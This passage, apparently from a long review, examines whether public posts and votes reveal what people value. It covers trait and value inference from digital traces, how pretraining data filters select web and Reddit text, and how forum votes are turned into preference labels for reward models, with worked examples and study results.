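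Kalimeri and colleagues had only the names of sites and apps, not the participants' posts, and they expected words to be more revealing. But they cite a 2014 study by Chen and colleagues that used language from social media, with scores of 56 to 61 per cent. These percentages are hard to compare with results for traits, which are usually correlations. If the scores follow a bell curve, 60 per cent is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.22. The table uses this conversion for the last two rows.

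| Evidence | Who or what judged it | What they inferred | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social network profiles, US and Germany | Strangers | Five traits | 0.13 to 0.41 |
| Status updates, China | Strangers | Five traits | 0.17 to 0.27 |
| Facebook likes | Software | Five traits | 0.29 to 0.43 |
| Language on social media | Software | Schwartz values | about 0.13 to 0.24 |
| Websites and apps | Software | Schwartz values | about 0.22 |

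Correlations tend to be higher for traits than for values, but the ranges overlap, and the studies differ in their methods and in how much material they had per person. A correlation of 0.22 could support conclusions about large groups if the errors cancelled out, but it is far too low for ranking individuals by what they value.

### Reddit communities and national surveys

To check their value profiles of Reddit communities, Borenstein and colleagues compared how often posts in the communities for US states concerned tradition with surveys of those states. The correlation was 0.55 with how conservative the state was and 0.63 with how religious it was, both much higher than any of the figures for individuals.

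But this comparison used the software's score for whether a post concerns tradition, not its separate score for approval or disapproval. The religion and atheism communities both scored high on tradition and had a negative stance towards it. The pattern among states may therefore mean that people in religious states mention tradition more, possibly to complain about it. The scores would then reflect life in those states, but not necessarily what the people posting value.

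In a wider comparison, Borenstein and colleagues gathered Reddit posts for 32 countries in each country's main language, translated them into English and compared all ten values with questionnaire results. The average correlation was −0.03, which means there was almost no agreement on average. They suggest that Reddit's users differ from the people who answer surveys, or that people online are mostly reacting to something. Translation errors could also have contributed. They advise researchers not to treat value profiles drawn from posts as a direct substitute for surveys.

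Communities with many members in common had more similar profiles than randomly paired ones (similarity of 0.81 compared with 0.64). In a 2023 study of 19,000 Reddit users, van der Meer and colleagues found that differences between people's value profiles were associated with how much they disagreed with each other. According to Epstein and colleagues, that study built its profiles from the users' comments. It links values in text to how people behave in an argument, but not to anything they do away from the site.

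### Private conversations

Unlike public posts, the chat histories that Koo and colleagues studied were written for particular friends, relatives and coworkers. The 18 participants supplied 79 chat logs, and software matched unseen conversations to the right chat 36.8 per cent of the time, compared with 23.0 per cent by chance. A single conversation is therefore weak evidence of which relationship it came from.

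Excluding neutral answers, participants agreed with the software about the direction in which their chats differed 71.2 per cent of the time. However, the software chose the questions, asking each participant about up to ten of the largest differences it had found, all of them statistically significant. Koo and colleagues defend this by arguing that people can't judge very small differences in their own behaviour. That is reasonable, but it means the 71.2 per cent applies only to the clearest differences, and the software's accuracy on a typical difference is probably lower.

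When participants looked at the conversations behind their profiles, some found mistakes. The software had counted a joke between one man and his mother as evidence of low universalism. It attributed another man's hard work on a group project to concern for the group, but he said he "just wanted to get things done." Other differences were real but reflected the situation. A student who led one group project and was an ordinary member of another showed more power and less benevolence in the one he led. A reader who knew only that project could have mistaken the demands of the role for his priorities, which is a reason to record the audience and setting along with the text.

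### The questionnaire as a yardstick

Most of these studies treat questionnaire answers as the truth and count any difference in the posts as an error. But questionnaires are also self-descriptions, and evidence from anonymous surveys suggests that people flatter themselves there too. Depending on how they do so, the match between posts and questionnaires can look too good or too bad.

In the shelter example, a post correlated with its author's real attitude at 0.71 because she adjusted it for her audience. Suppose her questionnaire answers are distorted to the same degree. If she flatters herself in the same way in both, the post and the questionnaire correlate perfectly. If the two distortions are unrelated, the correlation is only 0.5, even though the post is equally good evidence of her attitude in both cases.

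One strength of Back and colleagues' American sample is that it includes reports from friends, who don't fully share a person's wish to think well of herself. But friends are also part of the audience she usually presents herself to, so they may know her public self best.

Questionnaires are also imprecise. In Kalimeri and colleagues' data, the internal consistency of the value scales, which indicates how closely answers to questions about the same value are related, ranged from 0.60 for tradition to 0.86 for achievement. If internal consistency is treated as reliability, 0.60 would limit the tradition scale's correlation with even a perfect measure of tradition to about 0.77. This imprecision explains little of the poor performance of digital traces, since correcting a correlation of 0.22 for that much noise raises it only to 0.28.

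A deeper objection is that posts and questionnaires may measure different things. Schwartz's questionnaire asks about a person's priorities in general, while Koo and colleagues measured the values a person expresses in one relationship. They argue that researchers shouldn't automatically treat those expressed values as a noisy version of the general priorities. One participant said he valued achievement much more than his chats showed. Another found that the values he expressed in his longest relationship came closest to his questionnaire results, and he thought this was because the relationship covered so much of his life. Such mismatches need not be mistakes, since a value can matter a great deal to someone and rarely come up.

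Behaviour would be a more independent check, particularly when it requires people to give something up. Braghieri found that students' public answers predicted their donations less well than their private answers did. The studies of values in text described here mostly compare one set of words with another, rather than with behaviour.

### Why traits may show through better

Traits have an advantage because posting is itself behaviour. *Human and Computerized Personality Inferences from Digital Footprints on Twitter* (Costello, 2020) distinguishes deliberate identity claims from behavioural residue, the traces that people's habits leave behind. Goffman similarly distinguished the expressions people give from those they give off. A sociable person who posts about parties and replies to everyone leaves evidence of extraversion whether or not she wants to look sociable. Costello found that personality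 shows in the words people tweet, the accounts they follow and how they set up their profiles.

Neuroticism was the hardest trait for strangers to judge from profiles, and Back and colleagues note that it is hard to detect in any first encounter. Readers seem to judge a quality better when it often affects what people do in public. Values may do so less often, since Kalimeri and colleagues suggest that values and moral concerns often emerge only on specific occasions. Even then, values are harder to identify because people can do the same thing for different reasons.

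Suppose Ruth posts 20 times one spring, about her running club, her sister's wedding, a lost cat and the shelter. Nearly all of these posts reveal something about how sociable she is, but perhaps only two involve a choice between values. If each relevant post correlates at 0.1 with the quality being judged, and the errors are independent, then 20 relevant posts together correlate with it at 0.41, and two at only 0.14. Even the 0.14 assumes that she writes candidly when her values conflict. Her post about the shelter left out her worry about the street, so a reader wouldn't know that she was weighing one value against another.

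## How public posts enter pretraining data

A developer collecting trillions of tokens for pretraining usually doesn't know who wrote a given page, and can't check whether Ruth's posts describe her accurately by giving her a questionnaire or talking to her friends, as a psychologist could. But the developer chooses which pages to keep, and those choices affect whose words a model learns from and how much it can learn about the readers those people were writing for. Most published data recipes come from open projects. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dolma* that the makers of commercial models rarely give details of their data.

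### Votes on links and votes on posts

OpenAI used Reddit votes to choose training text for GPT-2, its 2019 language model. OpenWebText2's *WebText Background* explains that the company needed about 40 gigabytes of good text, and that the quality of pages from a general web crawl was unreliable. OpenAI therefore built a dataset called WebText from the links in every Reddit submission up to December 2017 with a score of 3 or more. It downloaded the linked pages and removed duplicates, Wikipedia articles and non-English pages.

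Reddit users voted on links, but WebText's text came from the linked pages. If someone in Ruth's town had posted a newspaper article about the shelter and the post had scored 3, WebText could have included the article but not the Reddit argument about it. The votes are some evidence of what Reddit's users thought worth reading, but hardly any evidence of what the journalist values.

Soldaini and colleagues included the text of Reddit posts and comments in Dolma, a public dataset of 3 trillion tokens. This text was written between 2005 and 2023 and makes up about 3 per cent of the tokens. The researchers dropped comments shorter than 500 characters and submissions (the posts that start a thread) shorter than 400. They set a lower minimum for submissions because these had looked better on inspection. They also dropped comments with fewer than 3 net votes, because low scores are more common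 deep inside a thread and on content likely to set off emotionally charged exchanges. WebText had already used votes in this way.

These rules would select different posts from Ruth's town than the ten-upvote minimum that Borenstein and colleagues used. Dolma would exclude Ruth's post despite its 200 net votes, because its two sentences total only 77 characters. The post that weighed the shelter's benefits against its location earned only four votes, but Dolma would keep it if it were at least 400 characters long. A length rule probably removes many slogans, along with short, sincere remarks. The vote rule removes comments that readers disliked, including some unpopular opinions. It was also partly a rule against heated argument, whereas Twitter's ranking algorithm made angry tweets more prominent.

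Soldaini and colleagues also deleted individual sentences that a classifier flagged as hateful or sexually explicit, which can leave a post calmer than its author wrote it. They tried two cut-offs on web pages. The stricter one removed around a third of the text and produced better models, but they chose the looser one, which removed 5 to 7 per cent, because they needed the tokens. The amount of hostility in Dolma therefore depends partly on how much text its makers wanted. They object to calling such rules "quality" filters, writing that the selection criteria are "inherently ideological".

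### How a classifier learns to recognise quality

Dolma uses handwritten quality rules. For *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) instead trained a classifier to choose which text to keep, and other developers have since widely adopted that classifier.

1. The researchers assembled 200,000 examples of good text. Half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of synthetic instructions and responses. The other half came from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit community where people ask for simple explanations. Each Reddit example joined a question to its top-scoring answer. The question needed a score of at least 0, the answer a score of at least 5, and the thread at least three comments. If two answers tied, the longer one won.
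2. They took another 200,000 documents at random from web pages that had passed only basic cleaning, and labelled these as negative examples.
3. They trained a simple program called fastText to tell the two sets apart by the words and two-word phrases in each document.
4. They used it to score every page in their collection, and kept the top 10 per cent.

A page's score is the probability that it belongs with the good examples. Because the two sets are the same size, an ideal classifier would give a page the score

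f₊ / (f₊ + f₋),

where f₊ is how common such a page is among the good examples and f₋ is how common it is among the random ones. A page that is nine times as typical of the good examples scores 0.9. FastText only approximates this, since it looks at words and pairs of words. "Quality" here means resemblance to synthetic answers and popular explanations, so a clear explanation of how a shelter gets planning permission would probably score well. A list of products or a rambling diary entry probably wouldn't.

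The votes matter less here than they may seem to, because the negative examples were random web pages rather than unpopular answers to the same questions. The classifier therefore had no direct way to learn what makes one answer more popular than another, and it might have learned much the same thing from random r/ExplainLikeImFive answers. Reward models trained on pairs of answers to the same question depend far more on which answer was preferred.

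Li and colleagues judged each filter by the benchmark scores of models trained on its output. One of their measures averages scores on 22 tasks, where 0 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is a perfect score.

| Examples of good text | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Synthetic instructions and r/ExplainLikeImFive | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 |

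The last row, which is close to WebText's standard of quality, had the worst result. The winning set mixes two sources, so this comparison can't show how much the Reddit half contributed. Links from other websites are another sign of public approval, but selecting pages from heavily linked sites gave slightly worse results than not selecting at all. Li and colleagues also found that human judgments of quality were of limited use in finding good training data. None of these tests measured whether the selected text fairly represents what its writers think.

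### What the classifier leaves out

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages by topic and measured how filtering changed the mixture. Filtering with the DataComp-LM classifier raised the share of text about politics from 7.9 to 12.4 per cent and lowered the share about home and hobbies from 5.9 to 2.4 per cent. Text about home and hobbies was thus about a quarter as likely to survive as text about politics. The share about social life fell only from 4.8 to 4.4 per cent, so the classifier doesn't seem to remove text about everyday personal matters in general.

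Braghieri and others found that an audience changes what people say about politics. If the extra political text consisted of personal posts, filtering would have made the data worse evidence of private views. But much of it may be news and analysis, and the topic shares don't distinguish these from personal posts.

The classifier also selects among pages on the same subject. When Wettig and colleagues reproduced its mixture of topics and formats without its scores, the resulting models did considerably worse. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score* that the filtered text contained too little about programming, and that models trained on it were worse at code than models trained on a more varied selection.

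Another classifier, described in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), rates pages by educational value and was trained on ratings from a language model. Filtering with it increases the share of text about education and history and reduces the share about entertainment, business and travel. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) applied this classifier and one based on DataComp-LM's to the same crawl, and only 368 websites ranked in the top 1,000 for both. Two developers who filter the same crawl for "high-quality" pages can therefore end up with text from largely different websites.

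### Whose pages the filters remove

Topics give only an indirect idea of who gets left out. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studied the people more directly, using "about" pages from 10.3 million websites to identify the creators' interests, occupations and locations. It then ran another page from each site through ten filters that developers had used to select high-quality or English text. The results therefore show whose writing the filters remove, not which self-descriptions they remove.

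Lucy and colleagues simulated a strict developer, who keeps only the highest-scoring 10% of pages, and a lenient one, who removes only the lowest-scoring 10%. If a filter affected all roles equally, every percentage in the table would be about 10%.

| What the filter takes as good text | Kept most often by the strict developer | Among those removed most often by the lenient developer |
|---|---|---|
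| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developers (43%), game designers (39%) | Home inspectors (31%), realtors (26%) |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | Correspondents (32%), mayors (30%) | Quilters (25%), crafters (24%) |
| Wikipedia articles | Laureates (35%), sopranos (33%) | Wedding planners (21%), people who call themselves "momma" (20%) |

The first row shows how Reddit users' preferences can affect which pages are selected from other sites. Users share links about games and software, and a classifier trained on those pages learns their vocabulary. When the classifier is applied to sites that nobody posted on Reddit, a game developer's page has more than four times the average chance of passing a strict filter.

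Some of these removals matter little for evidence about values, since a realtor's page may be mostly advertising. Losing the quilters' and mothers' pages matters more, because someone who writes about what she makes for her family may show what she cares about without arguing for it. However, Lucy and colleagues didn't measure anyone's values, so how much the filters change the mixture of values is unknown.

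Nearly all the filters favoured individuals' pages over organisations', even on the same topic, although the researchers had expected them to favour organisations' polished prose. One set of handwritten rules removed 25.9 per cent of individuals' pages and 28.3 per cent of organisations'. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower on classifiers meant to identify good text, though the relationship was weak. Topic generally affected these scores more than location did. Some programs for detecting English had a stronger geographical bias, and one was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed languages, and others were in English but full of names the software didn't recognise as English.

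Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, while developers usually apply several in a row. Their study also doesn't cover the DataComp-LM classifier. But it does show that a large dataset can have a second selection effect, in addition to the one caused by people staying silent. Ruth's neighbour may be missing from the dataset even if he published his honest opinion on his own website.

### Recent recipes and private data

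More recent open models use Reddit in less obvious ways. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the web pages used to pretrain OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, were the 10 per cent ranked highest by the DataComp-LM classifier. Votes in r/ExplainLikeImFive helped to select these pages through the classifier. The developers added academic papers, mathematics, code and Wikipedia, but left out Dolma's Reddit posts, which Soldaini and colleagues had carefully filtered.

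IBM used the same classifier to build a dataset of about 10 trillion tokens, described in *GneissWeb* (Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025). It combined the classifier with measures of readability and a second classifier, trained on synthetic textbooks, stories and blog posts, plus some web pages that a language model had rated as educational. IBM wanted enough text for a long first stage of training, so it kept about two thirds of the tokens it started with, rather than a tenth. Less selective filtering like this leaves more room for ordinary writing.

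Reddit data returned in another form in the successor to OLMo 2. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes pretraining on 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other sources, followed by a shorter stage on 100 billion selected tokens. "Reddit To Flashcards", a collection of synthetic questions and answers based on Reddit content, makes up 5.9 per cent of that second stage. This rewriting may preserve the facts in a discussion, but probably not much of how people spoke to each other.

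Companies can also get posts directly from the platforms. Reddit agreed in 2024 to license its content to Google and OpenAI. Meta began training models in 2025 on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the European Union, and xAI has trained its Grok models on public posts from X. Platforms hold information that a copied page may lack, such as who could see a post, which comment it answered and how many people liked it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any of this information reaches the models. Li and colleagues note that even developers who release a model's weights describe its training data only in broad terms.

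Training only on public posts protects the privacy of what people wrote for their friends, but it selects the writing with the largest potential audience. In the models of Frankel and Kartik and of Ali and Bénabou, that writing is the weakest evidence of what people privately want.

### Whether prediction is a way of inferring values

It is tempting to say that pretraining treats all these posts as evidence of what people value. As a description of the training objective, that is wrong. For each token in the data, the penalty is

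−ln P(token | the tokens before it),

and training adjusts the model to make the average penalty smaller. If Ruth's post is in the data, training makes "roof" more probable after "Everyone deserves a". The calculation has no term for whether she meant it, or for what she would give up to bring it about.

A model trained this way could learn how people adjust to an audience. Suppose the data contain 900 signed posts about the shelter, 80 per cent favourable, and 100 anonymous survey answers, 50 per cent favourable. Because the average penalty is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the actual shares, what the model learns depends on whether the text has a heading that gives its source.

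| Heading before the text | Probability that the text is favourable |
|---|---|
| "Posted on the town's page" | 80% |
| "Anonymous survey" | 50% |
| None | 77% |

A model trained with the headings in effect learns the public-private gap, while one trained without them learns an average dominated by the signed posts, because there are more of them. Removing the headings removes only the information about the setting. The posts are no less honest, and the training objective is the same.

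Predicting text arguably involves some inference about values. The second half of a long post is easier to predict if the first half gives some idea of what its author cares about, so training may lead a model to represent the author's attitudes even though the training objective doesn't include them. Finding out how far this happens, and why pretrained models from different developers express somewhat different values, requires testing the models themselves.

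Even a model that predicted Ruth's writing perfectly would not be enough to determine her goals. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour isn't enough, and the model would cover only her words. It also couldn't learn about worries that nobody in town writes down.

### What disappears with the setting

Text without its heading still contains clues about the kind of page it came from. People write differently in a product review and a family blog, and a model can often distinguish the two. Wettig and colleagues relied on this when they used a language model to sort pages by format from the text and web address alone. The model could not clearly classify some pages as either comment sections or discussion forums, so they merged the two categories. People commenting on a news story may imagine a quite different audience from people posting to a forum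 of regulars, and this kind of difference is hard to recover afterwards.

Dolma removes a more specific clue by separating Reddit posts and comments from their threads. Soldaini and colleagues tested treating every post and comment as a separate document, joining the comments in a thread into a dialogue, and combining the original post with all its comments. Small models trained on separate documents did best on benchmarks, possibly because joining the pieces required artificial formatting, so Dolma uses that method. If one of Ruth's neighbours writes a long, conciliatory reply to someone who is furious about the shelter, in Dolma it looks like a mild opinion that he offered unprompted. The benchmarks tested things like science questions and common sense, so they give little indication of whether models learn less about how people address one another when the thread is gone.

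Dataset builders also discard votes after using them to filter comments. A comment that scored 3, just enough to be included, then looks no different from one that scored 3,000. If the scores were kept, a model could learn which opinions each community rewards, and so which ones its members had a reason to exaggerate, though the scores still wouldn't reveal what the commenters valued.

The loss of authorship may be the most serious loss for anyone who later wants to infer values from the posts. Comparing what Ruth tells two audiences requires knowing that she wrote both posts. If her posts become separate documents without her name, a model can still learn that one community is more favourable to the shelter than another, but not whether the same people are changing what they say or different people are speaking.

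### Reading values from the finished model

Posts become evidence of values when someone interprets what a model produces. A consultant might ask the model trained without headings to write 100 residents' opinions of the shelter, count 77 favourable ones and report 77 per cent support. That figure may be an excellent forecast of what residents will post, but it is 27 points higher than the support they express anonymously, and neither figure establishes what they would say after reflection. The consultant's mistake is to treat how often people write something as a measure of how many of them believe it.

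With the headings, the consultant could ask for anonymous answers and get 50 per cent. A model that has learned how people adjust to an audience is useful only if the question specifies the audience, and many questions don't. "Is the shelter a good idea?" could come from a reporter, a neighbour or an official survey, and the model's answer will depend on which of these the wording most resembles.

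Further training makes the model answer most people in one consistent voice. When developers reward some answers over others, they choose among ways of speaking that the model learned from many writers addressing many audiences. If they reward whatever sounds most considerate, they may strengthen the manner people adopt when they want to look considerate. Pretraining teaches the model that manner, but it doesn't determine whether developers mistake it for the values people would endorse on reflection.

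## How votes become preference labels

When developers filter pretraining data by votes, the votes only affect which text a model trains on. Developers have also trained reward models directly on votes. If readers gave one reply more votes than another, the model learns to score that reply higher. This treats public approval as preference, and the labels become evidence of what voters value rather than what authors value. Voters have less reason to perform, because Reddit and StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, don't normally show who cast a vote. A resident who is afraid to argue with Ruth can still downvote her post.

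### From threads to comparisons

Judgments from paid workers are expensive. To get by with fewer of them, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, added a stage between ordinary pretraining and training on human comparisons. In this stage, the AI company Anthropic's models practised on millions of pairs from public websites:

- 5.8 million pairs of StackExchange answers to the same question, where the answer with more votes usually counted as better.
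- 1.1 million pairs of Reddit threads that were identical except for the last comment, where the comment with more upvotes counted as better.
- 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages from before and after an editor undid suspected vandalism, where the restored version counted as better.

The extra stage improved results when only a few hundred or a few thousand human comparisons were available, at least for models with more than about a billion parameters. All three sources helped, even on tasks that had little in common with them. The Wikipedia pairs involve no votes, so the improvement doesn't show that votes reveal what people value. Training a model to tell better text from worse may help wherever the examples come from.

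The models also learned more when Askell and colleagues discarded part of the ranking. They replaced each statement that A beats B with two simpler ones, that A is good rather than bad and that B is bad rather than good. With 500 human comparisons, this raised later accuracy by about 5 points on average. They suggest that learning a forum's exact ranking can hurt, because the model has to unlearn it when the next judges rank things differently.

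Counting votes requires deciding whose preference matters more. Askell and colleagues scored a StackExchange answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked the question had accepted it. Answers with 11 and 21 upvotes both score 4 before that bonus, so if the questioner accepted the one with 11, it wins by 5 to 4. WorldPM, a later project, counts acceptance as one extra upvote, so the other answer wins by 21 to 12. The two methods produce opposite preference labels for the same pair of answers because the first gives much more weight to the questioner's choice.

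### One pair, step by step

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (2023) contains 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit communities, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. The communities were chosen because their readers were likely to reward helpfulness and their comments had some objective basis. The dataset excludes communities devoted entirely to personal experience, though about a tenth of its pairs come from r/changemyview, where people debate their opinions.

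DagsHub, which hosts a copy of the dataset's description, gives the details of one pair. In November 2021 someone in a cooking community asked how to take raspberries apart into individual seeds. Two of the replies were these:

| | Reply about dye | Reply about an enzyme |
|---|---|---|
| What it says | Raspberry stains fade within weeks | An enzyme might break down the fruit |
| Time posted | 16:48:30 | 16:48:32 |
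| Net votes | 165 | 339 |
| Label | Less preferred | Preferred |

Suppose a reward model initially gives the dye reply a score of 1.0 and the enzyme reply 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the probability that the enzyme reply is preferred is 0.38, and the penalty is −ln 0.38, or about 0.97. Training raises the enzyme reply's score and lowers the dye reply's. If the enzyme reply reaches 1.2 and the dye reply 0.4, the probability rises to 0.69 and the penalty falls to 0.37.

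The label would be the same if the votes had been 3 and 2. It also doesn't show how many people upvoted both replies. Everyone who upvoted the dye reply may also have upvoted the enzyme reply, in which case no voter showed a preference for the dye reply. Or separate groups may have upvoted the two replies, in which case about a third of the voters favoured the dye reply. The Bradley-Terry rule describes a judge who chooses between two responses, whereas a thread gives vote totals from people who may have read only one of them.

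### What the timing rule removes

Early comments have more time to collect votes. Suppose 400 people read the first reply in a thread and 100 upvote it, while 100 people read a later reply and 60 upvote it. The first reply gets more votes, even though readers of the later one were more than twice as likely to upvote it.

The Stanford researchers therefore kept a pair only if the comment with more votes was not posted first. A later comment has had less time to collect votes, so if it still gets more, that is better evidence that readers preferred it. The rule makes little difference in the raspberry pair, because the replies arrived two seconds apart. It would matter more if Ruth's post, which got 200 votes, and the longer post weighing the shelter's benefits against its location, which got four, had been replies to the same question. Askell and colleagues describe no timing rule, so their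 method would label Ruth's post as better whichever came first, while the Stanford method would use the pair only if she had posted second.

Under this rule, the winner is almost always the later comment, so a model may learn to reward signs of lateness, such as correcting what someone else said. The rule also can't ensure that two comments had the same number of readers, because a site may show a popular late comment above older ones.

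The Stanford researchers warn that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries, and that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one. They also note that voters can see the current score, so the total may differ from what it would be if the same people voted independently.

### A random first vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, measured this last problem on a news site that works much like Reddit. Over five months they randomly upvoted some new comments, downvoted others and left the rest alone. MIT News reports that the experiment covered 101,281 comments. The next person to see a comment with an artificial upvote was 32 per cent more likely to vote for it, and the final ratings of these comments were 25 per cent higher on average. Random assignment means better writing can't explain the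 difference.

In one experiment, an artificial downvote attracted more downvotes, but it also prompted other readers to correct it with upvotes. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, a review that covers the experiment, describes the net effect as slightly positive but not statistically significant.

The first vote might have changed who voted rather than how people judged the comment. In a blog post, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), Taylor says that the researchers found little evidence of this and that changed opinions explain at least part of the effect. A secret ballot protects voters from their neighbours' disapproval, but not from the influence of the count, which these voters could see before they voted.

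Whether an early upvote changes a preference label depends on the margin between the two scores. If two equally good comments would each have finished with 8 net votes, one lucky early upvote would lift one of them to 10 on average, and it would be labelled the better comment. In the raspberry pair, an extra 25 per cent would raise the losing reply's score only from 165 to 206. The Stanford researchers suggest training on pairs in which the winner has at least twice the loser's score because these give a clearer signal. This should also guard against herding of average size, but not against the herding that lifted some comments most.

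Herding also varied by topic, appearing in stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about economics, information technology, fun or general news. Someone looking for evidence of people's values would probably turn first to politics and culture, where the votes were less independent.

### Fifteen million pairs

Stanford's successor dataset, *SHP-2*, adds StackExchange and contains over a million pairs. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Alibaba's Qwen team, first compared forums by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. The table shows how often the resulting models picked the right response in three sets of tests, where guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

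| Source of the votes | Human preferences | Questions with checkable answers | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 |
| StackExchange's mathematics board only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 |

The first column uses choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. RewardBench covers chat, reasoning and safety, and includes subtly flawed answers meant to fool a reward model. Reddit votes predicted the Chatbot Arena choices least well, but they did better than Quora votes on RewardBench and on checkable answers. Ranking the three forums by a single standard of quality would therefore be wrong.

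The most surprising result comes from the mathematics board, whose votes predicted general human preferences as well as votes from the whole of StackExchange. Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that human preferences carry over from one subject to another. But people who vote on proofs rarely have to choose between, say, tradition and equality. The preference that carries over is probably for answers that are correct, complete and relevant. Almost everyone wants those qualities, so preferring them, like approving of kindness, reveals little about a person's values. The Stanford researchers report that models trained on the votes of one community, such as cooking, do poorly on unrelated communities, such as cars. This fits the same explanation, since general standards for a good answer may transfer even if a community's particular tastes don't.

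### Where more votes stopped helping

Wang, Lin and colleagues then trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs. The results depended on the kind of test.

- On adversarial tests, which ask a model to reject answers that look good but are wrong, incomplete or off the point, all three models kept improving as they saw more pairs.
- On objective tests, where someone can check the answer, the largest model improved throughout and the smallest didn't improve at all.
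- On subjective tests, which ask a model to predict what people or GPT-4 liked better, performance soon levelled off or got worse.

They attribute this to style. Many raters favour long answers with headings and lists, but WorldPM relied less on length as training went on, so it loses marks on tests whose raters reward length. Early in training, it was right 82 per cent of the time when voters had preferred the longer reply, but only 57 per cent when they had preferred the shorter one. The first figure then stayed roughly the same while the second rose.

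Style probably explains some of the result but not all of it. After the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of the subjective tests, but additional training pairs still didn't help, and the researchers don't determine why. One test used trained annotators who followed guidelines. Adjusting for style hardly changed its results, yet more data didn't improve performance there either.

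Disagreement among raters could also limit how well a model predicts their votes. If 60 per cent of people prefer one answer and 40 per cent the other, a model that gives each answer a single score can match at most 60 per cent of their choices, however many votes it has learned from. This limit would apply whether the raters disagreed over values or over length. But these tests measured which answer somebody liked. None compared the model's scores with the rater's values, or with what the rater would endorse after reflection, so good or bad results on them are not evidence of whether votes reveal values.

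### Are odd votes mistakes?

Sometimes voters prefer an answer that a strong reward model scores lower. In one of WorldPM's training pairs, someone asked whether a planet that always keeps the same face to its star could have gravity. A short answer got four votes, and a much longer one that ended by apologising for its English got none. Voters may have objected to the longer answer's physics, length or English, but the preference label is the same whatever the reason.

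Wang, Lin and colleagues argue that developers should treat such votes as genuine preferences, even when they seem to contradict each other. They used an existing reward model to set aside pairs that it ranked differently from the voters, and trained a new model on those pairs alone. The new model matched human preferences only 37 to 38 per cent of the time, so reversing its choices would have matched them about 62 per cent of the time, almost as often as a model trained on the other pairs. The researchers take this as a sign that the pairs they set aside are just as informative but reflect opposing preferences.

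However, the experiment would give much the same result if voters had tossed coins. The reward model would disagree with about half the tosses, and a model trained on those labels would learn the reverse of the reward model's judgments. The experiment can't distinguish a real minority preference from a random mistake. It does support the paper's more practical warning that filtering votes this way can replace the voters' preferences with those built into the filter.

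The votes can improve a commercial developer's results, whatever they measure. When Alibaba's researchers used WorldPM as the starting point for a reward model in their own training process, the trained language model's score on an internal creative writing test rose from 73.5 to 78.1.

### Verdicts on other people's quarrels

Moral questions should reveal more about values than questions about food do. On Reddit's r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers reply with a verdict and usually a reason. Askell and colleagues left this community out of their Reddit data because it overlapped with one of their later training sets. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) uses it as the source for a dataset of 32,766 stories and 626,714 verdicts, with a median of eight verdicts per story.

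Unlike ordinary votes, these verdicts are comments that appear under a username, so storytellers and commenters are both presenting themselves in public. The storyteller is a party to the quarrel and chooses what to include. Some storytellers revise their posts in response to comments, so Lourie and colleagues recovered the original wording from copies that an automated account had saved. Commenters can try to appear fair, loyal or hard to fool, and they risk little by condemning a stranger.

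Lourie and colleagues report shares for part of the dataset, in which 54 per cent of verdicts blamed only the other person, 30 per cent blamed only the storyteller and 9 per cent blamed nobody. In *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025) found that about 70 per cent of verdicts in a related dataset cleared the storyteller. They suggest that people may dislike using the harsh label, or that storytellers may describe themselves favourably.

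The second explanation can account for a skew even if every reader is candid. Suppose 50 of 100 storytellers were in the wrong in their quarrels, but 15 of those 50 tell the story so favourably that any fair reader would side with them. Readers will then side with 65 of the 100. A model trained on these verdicts could learn what readers condemn, but it could also learn how to describe one's own behaviour to avoid being condemned.

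Lourie and colleagues train models to predict how readers' verdicts on a story will divide, rather than a single verdict. They also train them to distinguish an uncertain prediction from a prediction that readers will split evenly. This preserves disagreement that a majority label would hide, but it doesn't correct for how the storyteller or the commenters present themselves to their audience.

They also counted only direct replies to the story, partly to make the verdicts more independent. But someone who replies directly can still read the other verdicts first. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) shows that learning how others judged a dilemma can affect people's own judgments. The study's 2,159 participants each judged two dilemmas from the same community, then judged them again. After learning how Reddit users had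 divided, people changed their verdict or became less confident 15.9 per cent of the time, compared with 5.3 per cent in a control group. Where they had room to become more confident, they did so 25.9 per cent of the time, compared with 8.6 per cent in the control group.

These participants saw percentages but no arguments, and they answered a survey rather than posting a comment, so concern for an audience is unlikely to explain most of the change. Some may reasonably have treated many other readers' judgments as evidence about a difficult case. Even so, verdicts from people who have read one another's provide less information than the same number of independent verdicts.

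### What Delphi took from Reddit

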